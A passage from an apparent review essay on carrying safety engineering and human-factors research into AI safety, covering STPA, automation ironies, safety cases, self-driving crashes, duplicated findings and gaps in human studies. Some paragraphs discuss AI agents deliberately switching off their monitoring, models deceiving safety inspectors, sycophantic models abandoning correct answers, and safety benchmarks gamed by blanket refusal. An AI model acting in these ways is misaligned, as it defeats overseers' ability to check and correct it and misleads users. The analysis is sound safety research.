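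A test of the model alone would reveal none of these problems. But Carlucci and colleagues derived them from diagrams and have not confirmed that any occurs at a real company, which would require records that only the AI companies have. They used language models to suggest many of the scenarios, and they dropped one of their patterns because it turned out to be unrealistic. They say other analysts would probably produce a different list.

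Using language models for hazard analysis brings its own risks. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to tools that do this and identifies hazards such as a tampered system description that steers the analysis.

Carlucci and colleagues presented their paper at an ICML workshop, where machine-learning researchers could easily come across it. The transfer of safety-engineering methods to AI may still depend on very few people. Sean Fillingham worked on both loss-of-control papers, and both teams thank Simon Mylius, who had already applied STPA to AI.

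### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

Many plans for safe AI agents have a person watch the agent and step in when necessary. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge explained why this is difficult in "Ironies of Automation", a 1983 article about industrial plants and aircraft. Designers automate a job because they consider people unreliable, but they leave people the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate. So operators mostly monitor the machine and take over when it fails.

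Taking over from an automated system requires more skill than normal operation, because something unusual has gone wrong. But operators who only watch get little practice and lose their skills, which doctors now call deskilling. Bainbridge expected this problem to get worse, because the first people to supervise an automated plant had once run it by hand and their successors would not have.

Monitoring is hard even for skilled people. Bainbridge cited research showing that nobody can pay attention for more than about half an hour to a display on which almost nothing happens. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. And if a computer makes decisions faster than a person can follow, the person can judge only whether the results look acceptable. An engineer who approves thousands of lines of an AI agent's code is in much the same position.

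Later experiments support much of this. In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer a simulated aircraft and manage its fuel while an automated system watched for engine faults. The volunteers caught 82% of the faults the system missed when its reliability kept changing, but only 33% when its reliability stayed constant. Volunteers whose only task was monitoring caught nearly all of them, so the faults were not simply too hard to see. The sessions were short, failures were frequent and none of the volunteers were professional pilots, so the percentages don't carry over to hospitals or software companies. But a busy physician approving drafts is more like the volunteers who had several tasks than those who only monitored.

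The evidence on lost skills is more mixed. In 2014, Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator with some of the automation turned off. The pilots had mostly kept their ability to read the instruments and fly by hand, even if they rarely practised. They had more trouble keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. People who supervise AI mainly need mental skills like these.

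A language model can also produce arguments for its own work, which is a difficulty plant operators didn't face. Carlucci and colleagues note that a reviewer usually reads the agent's explanation before or alongside its code. The reviewer may then check whether the code does what the explanation describes, without asking whether it should. They expect this to affect even careful reviewers with plenty of time, but measuring how much would require an experiment on people.

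Such experiments are rare in AI safety, partly because of researchers' attitudes. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui et al., 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics, 32 of them technical. The technical researchers tended to value studies of people less and to collaborate less with other disciplines. This is some of the direct evidence the acceptance view has lacked, although most respondents came from a single conference network. However, the most important barriers were practical ones such as time, money and access to participants, which better appreciation of human-factors research wouldn't remove.

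### Safety cases, from oil platforms to frontier AI

The safety case is the clearest example of an engineering idea that AI safety researchers have knowingly adopted. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use.

Nuclear plants in Britain already needed safety cases when the Piper Alpha oil platform exploded in the North Sea in 1988. The day shift had removed a safety valve from a pump for maintenance. The night shift didn't know this and restarted the pump, and 167 people died in the fires and explosions that followed. A public inquiry recommended requiring every offshore operator to write a safety case, and the government did so in 1992. Operators then had to show a regulator why their own platform was safe, instead of just following a list of rules.

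A safety case for the prescription assistant might begin with the claim that the assistant does not increase the number of dangerous prescriptions at the clinic. The argument could be that its drafts are rarely dangerous and that the physician and the pharmacist catch most of the dangerous ones. The evidence would include tests of the model and a trial in which researchers secretly put errors into drafts. A reviewer could challenge any part of this case, and the scenarios from an STPA would be a good source of challenges.

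In March 2025, Benjamin Hilton and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute published "Safety Cases: A Scalable Approach to Frontier AI Safety". They suggest that AI developers use safety cases to show their boards, customers or outside reviewers that a frontier model is safe. They also argue that writing and reviewing these cases would help companies keep many of the promises they made in the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a 2024 summit in Seoul.

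Researchers have also adapted safety cases to AI. A 2024 paper by Joshua Clymer and colleagues describes several arguments a developer could make, for example that a model is unable to cause a catastrophe, or that safeguards would stop it even if it tried. Unlike the operator of an oil platform, an AI developer may also need to consider whether the system is trying to deceive its inspectors.

Safety cases probably transferred so well because they don't require a particular kind of evidence, so AI researchers could use tests they already ran. STPA takes more work because researchers have to learn a new vocabulary and model their own organisation. The adoption of safety cases doesn't prove that they make AI safer, and Hilton and colleagues themselves list open questions about the method.

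In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft that had a safety case caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that the people who wrote the safety case had missed the danger, partly because they assumed that an aircraft with 30 years of service must be safe. Leveson has warned that people who set out to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. AI companies that write their own safety cases have a commercial reason to do the same, so outside reviewers need enough access to find what the safety cases leave out.

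### Automated driving

Self-driving cars have a large safety literature of their own, spread across engineering journals, conferences and standards. At least some of its contributors read machine-learning research. *A review on AI Safety in highly automated driving* (Wäschle, Thaler and colleagues, 2022) uses the term "AI safety", lists value alignment among its keywords, and takes its account of accidents, including reward hacking, from a well-known paper by machine-learning researchers.

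Some safety researchers concluded that machine learning could not fully satisfy the safety standards of the time. ISO 26262 was written for systems that engineers can divide into parts and check one by one, which doesn't work for a neural network. Training data can never cover everything a car might meet, and a car can be dangerous without any malfunction. This conclusion is now mainly of historical interest, because newer standards address some of these gaps. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise without a malfunction, and ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers AI in road vehicles. UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, is built around a safety case.

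One reason for relying on arguments is that test driving alone can't easily prove a car safe. If fatal accidents happen at a rate of r per mile, the chance of driving n miles without one is about e^(−rn). To be 95% confident that the true rate is below r, a company needs enough miles to bring this chance down to 5%:

n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to demonstrate their safety. A company would need 275 million miles without a death to show that its cars' fatality rate was no higher than the American rate at the time, roughly 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance, and a major software update could make the earlier miles less relevant. Frontier AI developers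 face a harder version of this problem because they replace their models often and want to rule out catastrophes that have never happened.

A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how much a test of the software can miss. In March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed her bicycle across a road. The software detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but kept changing how it classified her, and its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking while Uber's system was driving. It had also cut the number of operators in each test car from two to one, and the operator in this car was looking at a phone.

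US investigators named the operator's inattention as the probable cause of the crash, but also criticised Uber for weak safety procedures and for doing too little about its operators' complacency. A better image classifier, a second operator or working emergency brakes might have saved Herzberg.

### Systems without a fixed purpose or setting

Most of these methods come from industries where engineers know what a machine is for and where people will use it. A general-purpose language model has no specified purpose or setting. Rismani and colleagues warn that an analysis may not hold in a new setting, and Wäschle and colleagues describe the same difficulty for cars. A lane-keeping system has a clear purpose, but nobody can test it in every combination of weather and road markings. Barrett and colleagues add that traditional methods work best on systems that don't learn or develop new abilities.

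Leveson and Thomas partly answer this by pointing out that STPA doesn't need a finished design. A team can start with one controller, one action and one thing to control, then add detail as it learns more. STPA also doesn't require assuming that any part will behave as intended. Even if the physician in the prescription example were careless and the model unpredictable, the team would still want to keep penicillin away from allergic patients.

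Some researchers have adapted the method to learned behaviour. *RL-STPA* (2026) reinterprets its steps for controllers trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error with rewards. Carlucci and colleagues found that STPA needed little change for a coding agent. Functional resonance analysis needed more change, because it assumes that technology behaves much the same way every time.

The simplest reply is to analyse a particular use of a model instead of the model itself. This works for a clinic or a software company, but it doesn't cover someone at home who asks a public chatbot how many pills to take. That person has no physician or pharmacist to check the answer, and the developer can't analyse each of the millions of situations in which people use the chatbot. The developer could still analyse the controls those situations share, such as how it approves updates and responds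 to reports of harm.

An AI system that deliberately works around its safeguards poses a different problem. Carlucci and colleagues point out that functional resonance analysis assumes everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions. STPA handles deliberate evasion somewhat better because it lists unsafe actions, such as an agent switching off its own monitoring, whatever the motive. But engineers can block only the workarounds they have thought of, and a capable system might find others. Barrett and colleagues say it is an open question whether their framework can be applied to artificial general intelligence or superintelligence, and that there can be no evidence on this yet.

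## When the same finding is made twice

Bainbridge warned of lost skills in 1983, four decades before the Polish colonoscopy study found possible signs of deskilling in doctors. Two papers can report the same result for several reasons, most of which don't involve ignorance of the earlier paper. Pairs like this therefore don't prove that fields keep redoing each other's work.

### Four kinds of repetition

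In a replication, researchers check a result they already know. In the 1950s, the psychologist Solomon Asch had people match the length of a line after a group of actors had all given the same wrong answer. The real participants got 36.8% of these trials wrong. *The power of social influence*, itself a replication, mentions an analysis of 44 strict repeats with an average error rate of 25%. Those repeats were useful because they showed that the effect was real but probably smaller than Asch's figure.

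In a transfer, researchers apply a known idea in a new setting and credit its source. For example, safety cases came to AI from oil platforms, and doctors tried prompt injection on medical advice from AI.

Simultaneous discovery happens when people reach the same result at about the same time without access to each other's work. In the early 1970s, Stephen Cook in Toronto and Leonid Levin in Moscow independently showed that certain problems are as hard as any in a large class. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (Whitty, 2014) gives Cook's theorem as an example and treats repeated discovery as closely related to simultaneous discovery.

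Reinvention is a repeated discovery that reading could have prevented. A paper reinvents an earlier result if it meets four conditions:

1. The earlier result exists.
2. It answers the same question, not just a similar one.
3. The later authors could have found it before they finished.
4. They neither cite it nor build on it, and they present the result as new.

Availability matters because some discoveries stay hidden. The physicist and chemist Henry Cavendish left much of his work unpublished, and *Classics in Historiography of Science* notes that other scientists later made many of the same discoveries. These were not reinventions, because the later scientists could not have read his unpublished work.

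Citations alone don't show whether a finding was made independently. Alan Turing solved a problem in logic, then learned that Alonzo Church had also solved it, and cited him. Researchers also leave out citations for results that everyone knows, as when they use calculus without citing Newton. The test therefore asks whether the paper presents the result as new.

### Tai's formula

The clearest case comes from diabetes research, where doctors measure a patient's blood sugar several times after a glucose drink and use the area under the resulting curve to summarise the response. Tai (1994), in *A mathematical model for the determination of total area under glucose tolerance*, proposed dividing this area into rectangles and triangles and adding up their areas.

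Suppose the readings are 5, 9 and 6 millimoles per litre at 0, 60 and 120 minutes. The first hour gives a rectangle of 300 (60 × 5) and a triangle of 120 (60 × 4 ÷ 2). The second gives 360 and 90, for a total of 870. The trapezoid rule, which students learn in introductory calculus, uses the average of each pair of readings:

60 × (5 + 9)/2 + 60 × (9 + 6)/2 = 420 + 450 = 870

Tai's method is the trapezoidal rule, which Babylonian astronomers were using before 50 BCE and which any calculus textbook would have had. Le Floch, Escuyer and colleagues (1990) had written about methods for calculating these areas in *Blood Glucose Area Under the Curve*, published in the same journal, *Diabetes Care*, four years earlier. Tai still presented the formula as "Tai's Model", and neither the reviewers nor the editors objected. Tai's paper meets all four conditions.

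Readers quickly noticed, and the journal received several letters. One, by Jane Monaco and Randy Anderson, was titled "Tai's Formula Is the Trapezoidal Rule". Monaco and Anderson also pointed out that Tai had checked the formula against a count of squares on graph paper and treated the count as the true area. Tai replied that the formula came out of a session with a statistical adviser in 1981. Colleagues had been using it as "Tai's formula" and wanted something to cite.

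The rediscovery wasted little time, since it apparently took one meeting. The larger loss was missing what mathematicians already knew about the rule. For example, straight lines drawn between readings run below a rounded peak, so the rule underestimates the area there, and textbooks explain how large the error can be.

But the paper may also have met a need. Allison, Paultre and colleagues (1995), in *The use of areas under curves in diabetes research*, wrote that recent articles suggested many investigators were unclear about these calculations. Among other issues, they discussed whether to subtract the starting value first. In the example, that would reduce the area from 870 to 270, a far bigger difference than a better formula would make. Calculus textbooks were already available, but they evidently hadn't settled the matter for diabetes researchers.

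### Merton's defence of duplication

Complaints about duplicated research date back at least to the late 1820s, when followers of the French social thinker Saint-Simon lamented that scientists without an inventory of known discoveries risked repeating each other's experiments every day. The sociologist Robert Merton gave the best-known reply in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* (1963). He used "multiples" to mean discoveries that people make independently, whether at the same time or years apart, and thought they become almost inevitable once the necessary knowledge exists and enough researchers turn to the problem.

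Merton argued that all discoveries are "in principle multiples". In his view, when only one person made a discovery, somebody else was about to make it. The historian John Hedley Brooke summarises such a discovery as a forestalled multiple. The theory is hard to test, because a discovery made by only one person doesn't count against it.

Merton's case against calling duplication wasteful doesn't depend on that claim. When two scientists solve the same problem, we can't conclude that one of them was unnecessary, because we usually don't know how many others tried and failed. Suppose each team working on a problem has a 30% chance of solving it, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one succeeds is 51% with two teams and 83% with five. It reaches 97% with ten, but the tenth team adds only about one percentage point. Merton wanted to find the point where adding another team stops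 being worthwhile, and admitted that he had barely formulated the problem.

Merton also pointed out that a published discovery may go unnoticed, and that a second announcement gives it another chance. Independent discoveries tend to confirm each other, though he conceded that scientists have sometimes made the same mistake independently.

Merton's argument applies less well to reinvention than to simultaneous discovery. Having ten teams attack an unsolved problem makes it more likely that at least one will solve it. Once the answer is in print, another team's solution no longer serves that purpose, although it may help the answer reach new readers. Merton accepted that duplication may be wasteful on fairly routine problems. The benefit he describes is related to the one in Zollman's model, where researchers do better if they don't all give up on an idea at once.

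### Sycophancy and conformity

Researchers may have discovered sycophancy in AI twice. In October 2023, Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, posted a paper showing that language models often changed correct answers when a user disagreed. In 2025, a team of Israeli researchers published a study in *BMC Psychiatry* that adapted Asch's experiment to test whether a model conforms to other people's opinions. GPT-4o answered correctly on its own, but when five supposed peers had all chosen the same wrong answer, it got every psychiatric question wrong.

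The earlier machine-learning result was freely available, but it is doubtful that it answers the same question. Sharma and colleagues studied a model that gives way to its user, perhaps because its training rewarded answers people liked. In the psychiatric study, a model gave way to a group of third parties. Five matching opinions are also evidence, at least if the five people formed them separately. Asch's participants could see the lines for themselves, but a model asked to interpret a child's drawing might reasonably defer to five clinicians. An experimenter could separate deference to the user from deference to third parties by attributing the same wrong answer to the user in some trials and to absent colleagues in others.

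The study clearly transfers an idea from psychology, since Asch's name is in its title. Whether it also independently repeats a machine-learning finding depends on whether the team cited or used the sycophancy research. Chang and colleagues include the study in their review of medical robustness tests, but they recorded its task and method, not its references. The case for independent rediscovery is therefore unproven. Even if the study cited no machine-learning papers on sycophancy, the difference between deferring to a user and conforming to a group would weaken that case.

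The same review shows that the machine-learning term had reached medicine by then. Two of its 33 studies, on false drug requests and on advice about acid reflux, have "sycophancy" or "sycophantic" in their titles. Others refer to cognitive biases, "user-driven factors" or "authoritative and subjective cues". These probably overlap a good deal. Counting only matching terms would miss that overlap, but treating all the terms as equivalent would overcount reinventions.

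### Explanations that make people trust a machine more

Researchers in explainable AI build tools that show why a model gave a particular answer. According to Bo and colleagues, these researchers assumed that explanations would help people work with AI, but experiments later showed that explanations can increase over-reliance and make decisions worse. In one such experiment, Gagan Bansal and colleagues found in 2021 that explanations made people more likely to accept an AI system's advice whether it was right or wrong.

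Automation researchers had reported something similar in 2003. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues asked people to look for a camouflaged soldier in photographs with the help of an automated detector. Telling participants why the detector might make mistakes led them to trust and rely on it more, even when that trust was unwarranted.

These results are close but not the same. Dzindolet's participants received a general account of how the aid could fail, while Bansal's saw reasons for individual answers, so it would have been reasonable to run the second experiment after reading about the first. Some researchers in explainable AI also drew openly on the older work. In 2020, Yunfeng Zhang and colleagues tested whether explanations help people decide when to trust a model. They took the idea of "trust calibration" from automation research and cited that research, so their paper doesn't count as reinvention.

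The people who designed explanation tools without testing them on users don't fit the definition either, because they had no duplicate finding to publish. But if they had known the 2003 result, they might have tested their assumption sooner. This seems a more serious loss than a repeated experiment, and a count of reinventions would leave it out. Bo and colleagues worry that AI safety and ethics researchers could repeat the mistake on a larger scale by investing in technical remedies for harms before anyone has properly studied their effects on people.

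### Benchmarks and the theory of measurement

A benchmark is a standard set of tests for comparing models. Critics often object that a benchmark doesn't measure what it is named for. For example, a model could score well on a test of "safety" by refusing most requests. Psychologists call this a problem of construct validity, a term that Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl made standard in a 1955 article on psychological tests.

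This case clearly fails the test, at least for the best-known work. In 2021, Abigail Jacobs and Hanna Wallach published "Measurement and Fairness", which explained to computer scientists how the social sciences deal with qualities that nobody can observe directly. They credited those fields, so they were borrowing ideas rather than reinventing them. Lesser-known benchmark papers may contain real reinventions, since a researcher can easily notice that a test measures the wrong thing without having heard of Cronbach and Meehl.

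The idea has also reached some technical researchers. Six of the 17 people Bo and colleagues interviewed raised problems with construct validity, and three of the six did mainly technical work. One interviewee complained of an "obsession with a single metric". The interviewees had volunteered and were probably more interested than most in research on people, so this doesn't show how widespread the concern is.

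Jacobs and Wallach's article appeared 66 years after Cronbach and Meehl's. For most of that time the delay hardly mattered, because few people relied on AI benchmarks. It mattered more in the 2010s, when benchmark scores had become a standard way to judge progress. Citing the earlier article doesn't recover whatever researchers lost in the meantime.

### When a second discovery is worth having

None of the three AI cases is a proven reinvention, and two mostly involve transfer. This is evidence against the strongest version of the lost-knowledge view, that fields routinely repeat each other's work without noticing. The evidence is mild because these are popular topics, where researchers are especially likely to find earlier work. Reinvention is probably more common on obscure topics, where hardly anyone would recognise it.

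The obvious problem with duplicate findings is wasted effort, but in AI the waste may be smaller than it looks, because somebody has to repeat the tests anyway when developers replace a model. Unknowingly repeating experiments on people is more wasteful, because they are slower and more expensive and their results last longer.

Missing the later corrections to a finding usually does more harm than missing the finding itself. A team that independently discovers that people trust machines too much may recommend training and explanations, without knowing that others have tried both with disappointing results. If the team had read the earlier work, it could have started with remedies that nobody had tested yet.

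A second discovery can still persuade people who would have ignored the first. Doctors may take a warning about chatbots more seriously from a medical journal than from a preprint. But a paper that brings the earlier finding to a new field and cites it can usually persuade them just as well. Lee and colleagues cited computing research on prompt injection in a paper published in *JAMA Network Open*.

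The one benefit of researchers not knowing about each other's work is that they can confirm a finding independently. But researchers who do know about it can get most of that benefit by deliberately choosing different methods, and they can also compare their results.

### Measuring how often it happens

The citation studies of AI safety don't report how often findings are reinvented. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention reinvention as a danger of what they call compartmentalised coexistence, where safety and ethics researchers share venues but talk past each other. They class far more papers as disengaged, and reinventions seem more likely among these because their authors had even less to do with the other field.

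Counting multiple discoveries by hand is slow. Merton's collection had 264 cases, and a later one by Dean Keith Simonton reached 1,434 after a decade of searching, according to Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*. They use citations to find candidates automatically, starting from a measure of how far a paper displaces the work it cites:

D = (Nᵢ − Nⱼ) / (Nᵢ + Nⱼ + Nₖ)

Here Nᵢ is the number of later papers that cite the paper but none of its references, Nⱼ is the number that cite both, and Nₖ is the number that cite only the references. If these are 60, 20 and 120, D is 40/200, or 0.2. Li and colleagues looked for highly cited papers with a D above 0.2 and grouped those that shared a most-cited reference. Turing's and Church's papers form such a pair because both displaced a paper by Kurt Gödel.

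The method would work badly for reinvention between AI and medicine. Two papers from distant fields may have no references in common, which is what makes reinvention possible. The dataset also excludes conference papers, so it misses much of machine learning. A shared reference doesn't prove independence either. Li and colleagues pair Watson and Crick's paper on DNA with one by Franklin and Gosling, but Watson and Crick had seen some of Franklin's data. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) adds that D can hide simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other.

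A better study would start with findings instead of citations:

1. Draw a random sample of safety-relevant papers from machine learning, medicine, law and engineering, and write each main finding as a plain sentence without the field's jargon.
2. Search the other fields for earlier papers with the same finding. A language model could suggest candidates, and specialists from both fields would decide whether they answer the same question.
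3. Compare the date of the earlier paper's first public version with the date the later authors submitted theirs. If the gap is under six months, say, count the pair as simultaneous.
4. Read the later paper in full to see whether its authors cite the earlier work, or a review that describes it, and whether they present the finding as new.
5. Ask the later authors what they knew.

The interviews would help to interpret missing citations, but the answers would need some scepticism. Merton noticed that when a biography describes a scientist as indifferent to who came first, it often describes a dispute over priority a few pages later. A careless search could also mistake a preprint and its published version for two discoveries if their titles differ, as they do for Lee and colleagues' prompt-injection study.

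Suppose the team samples 400 papers, finds earlier equivalents for 60, and judges 25 of these to be reinventions. Reinventions then make up about 6% of all the papers, give or take roughly two percentage points, and 42% of the papers with earlier equivalents. The first figure is more useful for estimating wasted effort, and the second for judging how well researchers look for earlier work. Both would be too low if the search missed many earlier papers, so the team should hide some papers with known equivalents in the sample and see how many of those equivalents the searchers find.

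The team would also need to look for reinventions within each field. Machine-learning researchers overlook each other's papers too. If they reinvent results from their own conferences almost as often as results from medicine, the separation between fields explains very little of the problem.

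## What each side leaves unstudied

Leaving a question unstudied can be worse than wasting some effort on a repeated finding, because a danger may go unnoticed. Machine-learning researchers seldom study the people who use AI. Researchers in medicine and other fields do so more often, but many of them test models that newer ones have already replaced.

### Safety research without people

In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) drew up keywords for different kinds of harm and searched for them in the titles and abstracts of papers from NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR and the ACL's conferences from 2022 to 2025. Of about 18,000 papers from 2025, more than 2,000 matched a safety keyword, but only 10 concerned threats to people's thinking or mental health, and none was about deskilling.

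Different keywords could have given a different count. For deskilling, Chalkidis and Søgaard searched for "offload", "deskill" and "skill degradation", so a paper on "skill formation" would count only if its abstract also contained one of those terms. There were too many papers to check the results by hand, and they say they cared more about general trends than precise numbers. The search may well have missed a paper or two on deskilling, but even if it missed nine of every ten papers on thinking and mental health, the true total would be only about 100, or 0.6% of the year's papers.

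In *Whose Safety?*, Mírian Silva and Serena Oduro mainly studied whether AI safety research deals with harm to Black people, but they also measured what kinds of evidence safety researchers use. A language model first sorted 69,290 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 into safety, ethics, reliability and general machine learning, based on their titles and abstracts. A second model from the same family then reread the safety and ethics papers, removed those where safety or ethics was only a side issue, and recorded the methods and evidence in the remaining 2,182 safety papers and 4,226 ethics papers. A paper could have several kinds of evidence.

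| Method or evidence | Safety papers | Ethics papers |
|---|---|---|
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |
| Studies of people | 1.1% | 10.5% |
| Deployed systems | 0.8% | 4.8% |
| Audits | 0.4% | 4.9% |

The 1.1% counts only research about people, which Silva and Oduro label "studies of people". They had a separate label for papers in which people only rate a model's output, and they give no figure for it. Some of the other 99% of safety papers may therefore still involve human judgement.

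The narrow definition of safety also lowers the 1.1% figure. The safety class includes most interpretability research, which makes up 35% of the safety papers and rarely needs human participants. Research on harm to people mostly goes in the ethics class, so an experiment on whether judges follow a biased program would probably count as ethics. In the two classes combined, about 470 of 6,408 papers (7%) study people, which is several times higher but still low for research meant to protect people.

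Silva and Oduro had a model from another company repeat part of the classification, and one of them reviewed the disagreements. They report this check for the class, harm and race labels but not for the evidence labels. Abstracts can also leave out a small user study. Such errors are unlikely to explain a gap as large as 94% against 1%, but the last two safety figures represent only about 17 and 9 papers, so the difference between them means little.

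Neither search covers journals or preprints, where some AI developers do publish studies of people. Researchers at MIT, working with OpenAI, followed nearly 1,000 ChatGPT users for four weeks and found that those who spent more time with it tended to be lonelier and more emotionally dependent. In another preprint, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin gave 52 novice programmers a task with or without AI help. Those with help understood the code less well afterwards and weren't significantly faster.

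### Why safety researchers seldom run human studies

Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest that researchers prefer harms that the law already covers, that matter commercially, or that are easy to detect in a model's output, though they say this list rests heavily on their own perception. Bo and colleagues surveyed 32 technical researchers, 26 "sociotechnical" ones (such as psychologists and other social scientists), 25 in governance and 10 in philosophy and ethics theory. Respondents rated how much various obstacles had limited their research with people, from 0 (no impact) to 4 (high impact).

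| Obstacle | Technical | Sociotechnical | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lack of funding | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.3 |
| Lack of participants | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.8 |
| Uncertainty about methods | 1.9 | 0.87 | 1.6 |
| Preference for existing data | 1.7 | 0.71 | 1.3 |
| Ethics approval | 1.6 | 0.67 | 1.0 |
| Doubts about usefulness or robustness | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.2 |

Lack of time scored highest overall, at 2.6. Technical researchers were much less sure than sociotechnical researchers how to run a human study, but no more doubtful that it would be useful. This suggests they lack training more than respect for such studies.

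Another part of the survey gives some support to the opposite view. Respondents rated methods, some involving people and some not, for dealing with four risks: loss of programming skills, the decline of minority languages, biased decisions and human extinction. For serious risks that already exist, sociotechnical researchers rated the methods that involved people 0.74 points higher than the others on a five-point scale. This preference was 0.32 points smaller among technical researchers and 0.24 points smaller among governance researchers, though the governance difference could be due to chance.

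Technical researchers therefore still preferred human methods by about 0.4 points. The preference was another 0.33 points smaller for future risks, so they would have almost no preference on human extinction (0.74 − 0.32 − 0.33 = 0.09). Bo and colleagues describe technical researchers as undervaluing human research. But nobody knows the right rating, and sociotechnical researchers may overvalue the methods they were trained in.

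Technical researchers collaborated across fields less than sociotechnical or governance researchers did (p = 0.001 for each). Sociotechnical researchers did more human research than technical researchers (p < 0.001) and were more eager to include it in their work (p ≈ 0.01). In every group, researchers valued human research more than their current practice reflected.

The 17 interviews give a better idea of the obstacles. Some interviewees thought existing experiments were badly designed or measured vague ideas such as "trust" poorly. One pointed out that developers update models too often to test every version on people. One researcher had fully planned a roughly $300,000 study of how people work with AI, then lost the grant. Another said a computational paper costs less than $1,000.

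Research norms also discourage human studies. Several junior researchers had supervisors or institutions that opposed such studies or saw no value in them. One woman in a theoretical group avoided them because she expected colleagues to dismiss them as "'woman' research". Non-profit organisations and companies often have no ethics board to give approval, which makes a study hard to start even when everybody supports it.

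The sample came mostly from one conference network and included only 7 people from industry. Most of the interviewees already had some experience of human research. Bo and colleagues argue that committed sceptics were less likely to take part, so the real differences between disciplines are probably larger than they found. That is plausible but untested. The team members all do human research themselves, so they may be inclined to see its rarity as a problem.

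### How old the models in outside studies are

The best-measured weakness of outside research is the age of the models it tests. Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, collected 11,628 PubMed records from January 2023 to June 2026. For the half or so that named a model in the title or abstract, they measured the time from the release of the newest model family named to the paper's publication. The average rose from about four months to eighteen (1.33 to 6.08 quarters).

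Some increase was inevitable because old models keep getting older. If researchers had kept testing the same mix of model families as in 2023, the delay would have grown by 0.753 quarters every quarter. It actually grew by 0.329. Switching to newer models therefore prevented 56% of the increase:

(0.753 − 0.329) / 0.753 ≈ 0.56

Randomised trials, usually the strongest medical evidence, tested some of the oldest models. The median trial tested a model released 21 months earlier, compared with three months for preprints. But among studies of model families that developers were still updating, trials were no further behind than other papers. The main difference was that 62% of trials tested a discontinued family, compared with 16% of preprints. Bin Tareaf and colleagues conclude that the delay comes from the choice of model, not the time a trial takes.

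That conclusion seems too strong. If a team started a trial of GPT-3.5 in early 2023, when the model was widely used, and published in 2025, the trial would count as a study of a discontinued family only because it took two years. Comparing trials of current and discontinued models therefore can't distinguish a poor choice of model from a slow study. The comparison also includes only 22 trials of current models.

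Slow peer review explains only part of the delay. Gabashvili (2026), in *When Technology Outruns Science*, examined 1,845 publications from several fields, a large share of them medical. The newest model in each publication was a median of 474 days old when it was published. Where journals gave the dates, the model was typically 299 days old at submission, and the article appeared 137 days later. Of the articles published after a newer model had come out, 81% were already behind at submission. In preprints, the newest model was a median of 218 days old at posting.

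Gabashvili's sample is not random. Most of the earlier papers came from existing reviews, while nearly all those from 2026 came from new searches, so the yearly trend is less reliable than the overall delay. The delay for the 77 conference papers was 509 days, about the same as for the journal articles. The sample doesn't separate out the leading machine-learning conferences, so it can't show whether their papers are more up to date than medical ones.

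Age is also only a rough guide to how much weaker a model is. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) measured the gap with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. It gathered 18,574 evaluations from medicine, law, coding, education and science. Among the 12,668 that could be scored, the median paper tested a model 10.45 points below the best one available at the time. For comparison, 7.9 points separate Claude 3.7 Sonnet from Claude Opus 4.5. But few papers state when the tests took place, so most of the dates are estimates. In the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with a score, the gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose models more carefully, so the typical gap could lie between the two figures.

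Testing an old model is less of a problem if the researchers make clear that their results apply only to that model. Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts instead draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general. A doctor who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may not realise that the researchers tested a small, cheap model without its reasoning mode.

A model's age matters less for experiments on people than for claims about the model's accuracy. A hospital may also use an approved model for years, so a study of that model can still help the hospital's patients after better models appear. In Axios' *AI is advancing too quickly for research to keep up* (2026), the law professor Julia Powles argues that peer-reviewed studies are necessary because the only checks on AI development are inside the companies.

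### Small samples and missing details

Some outside studies are too small to show much about safety. In *Performance of large language models in mitral valve surgery patient education*, two surgeons rated the models' answers to seven questions. Even if a model answered all seven perfectly, its true error rate on similar questions could be as high as 41%. *Accuracy, readability, and bias of GPT-4o mini responses to oculoplastic patient questions* used 33 questions, which would reduce that limit to about 11%. Its researchers collected all the answers on one day in September 2024, about two years before they revised the manuscript. Both teams acknowledge that their samples were small. These two examples don't show how common the problem is, and AI developers' studies of people can be small too, such as the one with 52 programmers.

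Many papers also leave out details that another researcher would need to repeat the work. Bin Tareaf and colleagues found that only half of randomised trials that named a model gave its version or an equivalent detail, while 83% of studies comparing several models did. They looked only at titles and abstracts, so some trials may give the version in the full text. But once a company retires a model, nobody outside the company can repeat the test, even if they know the version. *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications* (2026) studies this problem in 5,242 papers. It treats open-weight models as never retired, since anyone can keep a copy.

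A machine-learning specialist might have prevented some of these omissions. Of the papers on reasoning models that Gringras and Salahshoor could read in full, only 21% stated whether the reasoning mode was on. But no study seems to have measured how much machine-learning expertise teams outside the field have, or whether teams with more of it do better. Researchers may also use an old or cheap model because it is all they can afford, so it would be unfair to infer ignorance from the choice of model alone.

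### Deception and loss of control

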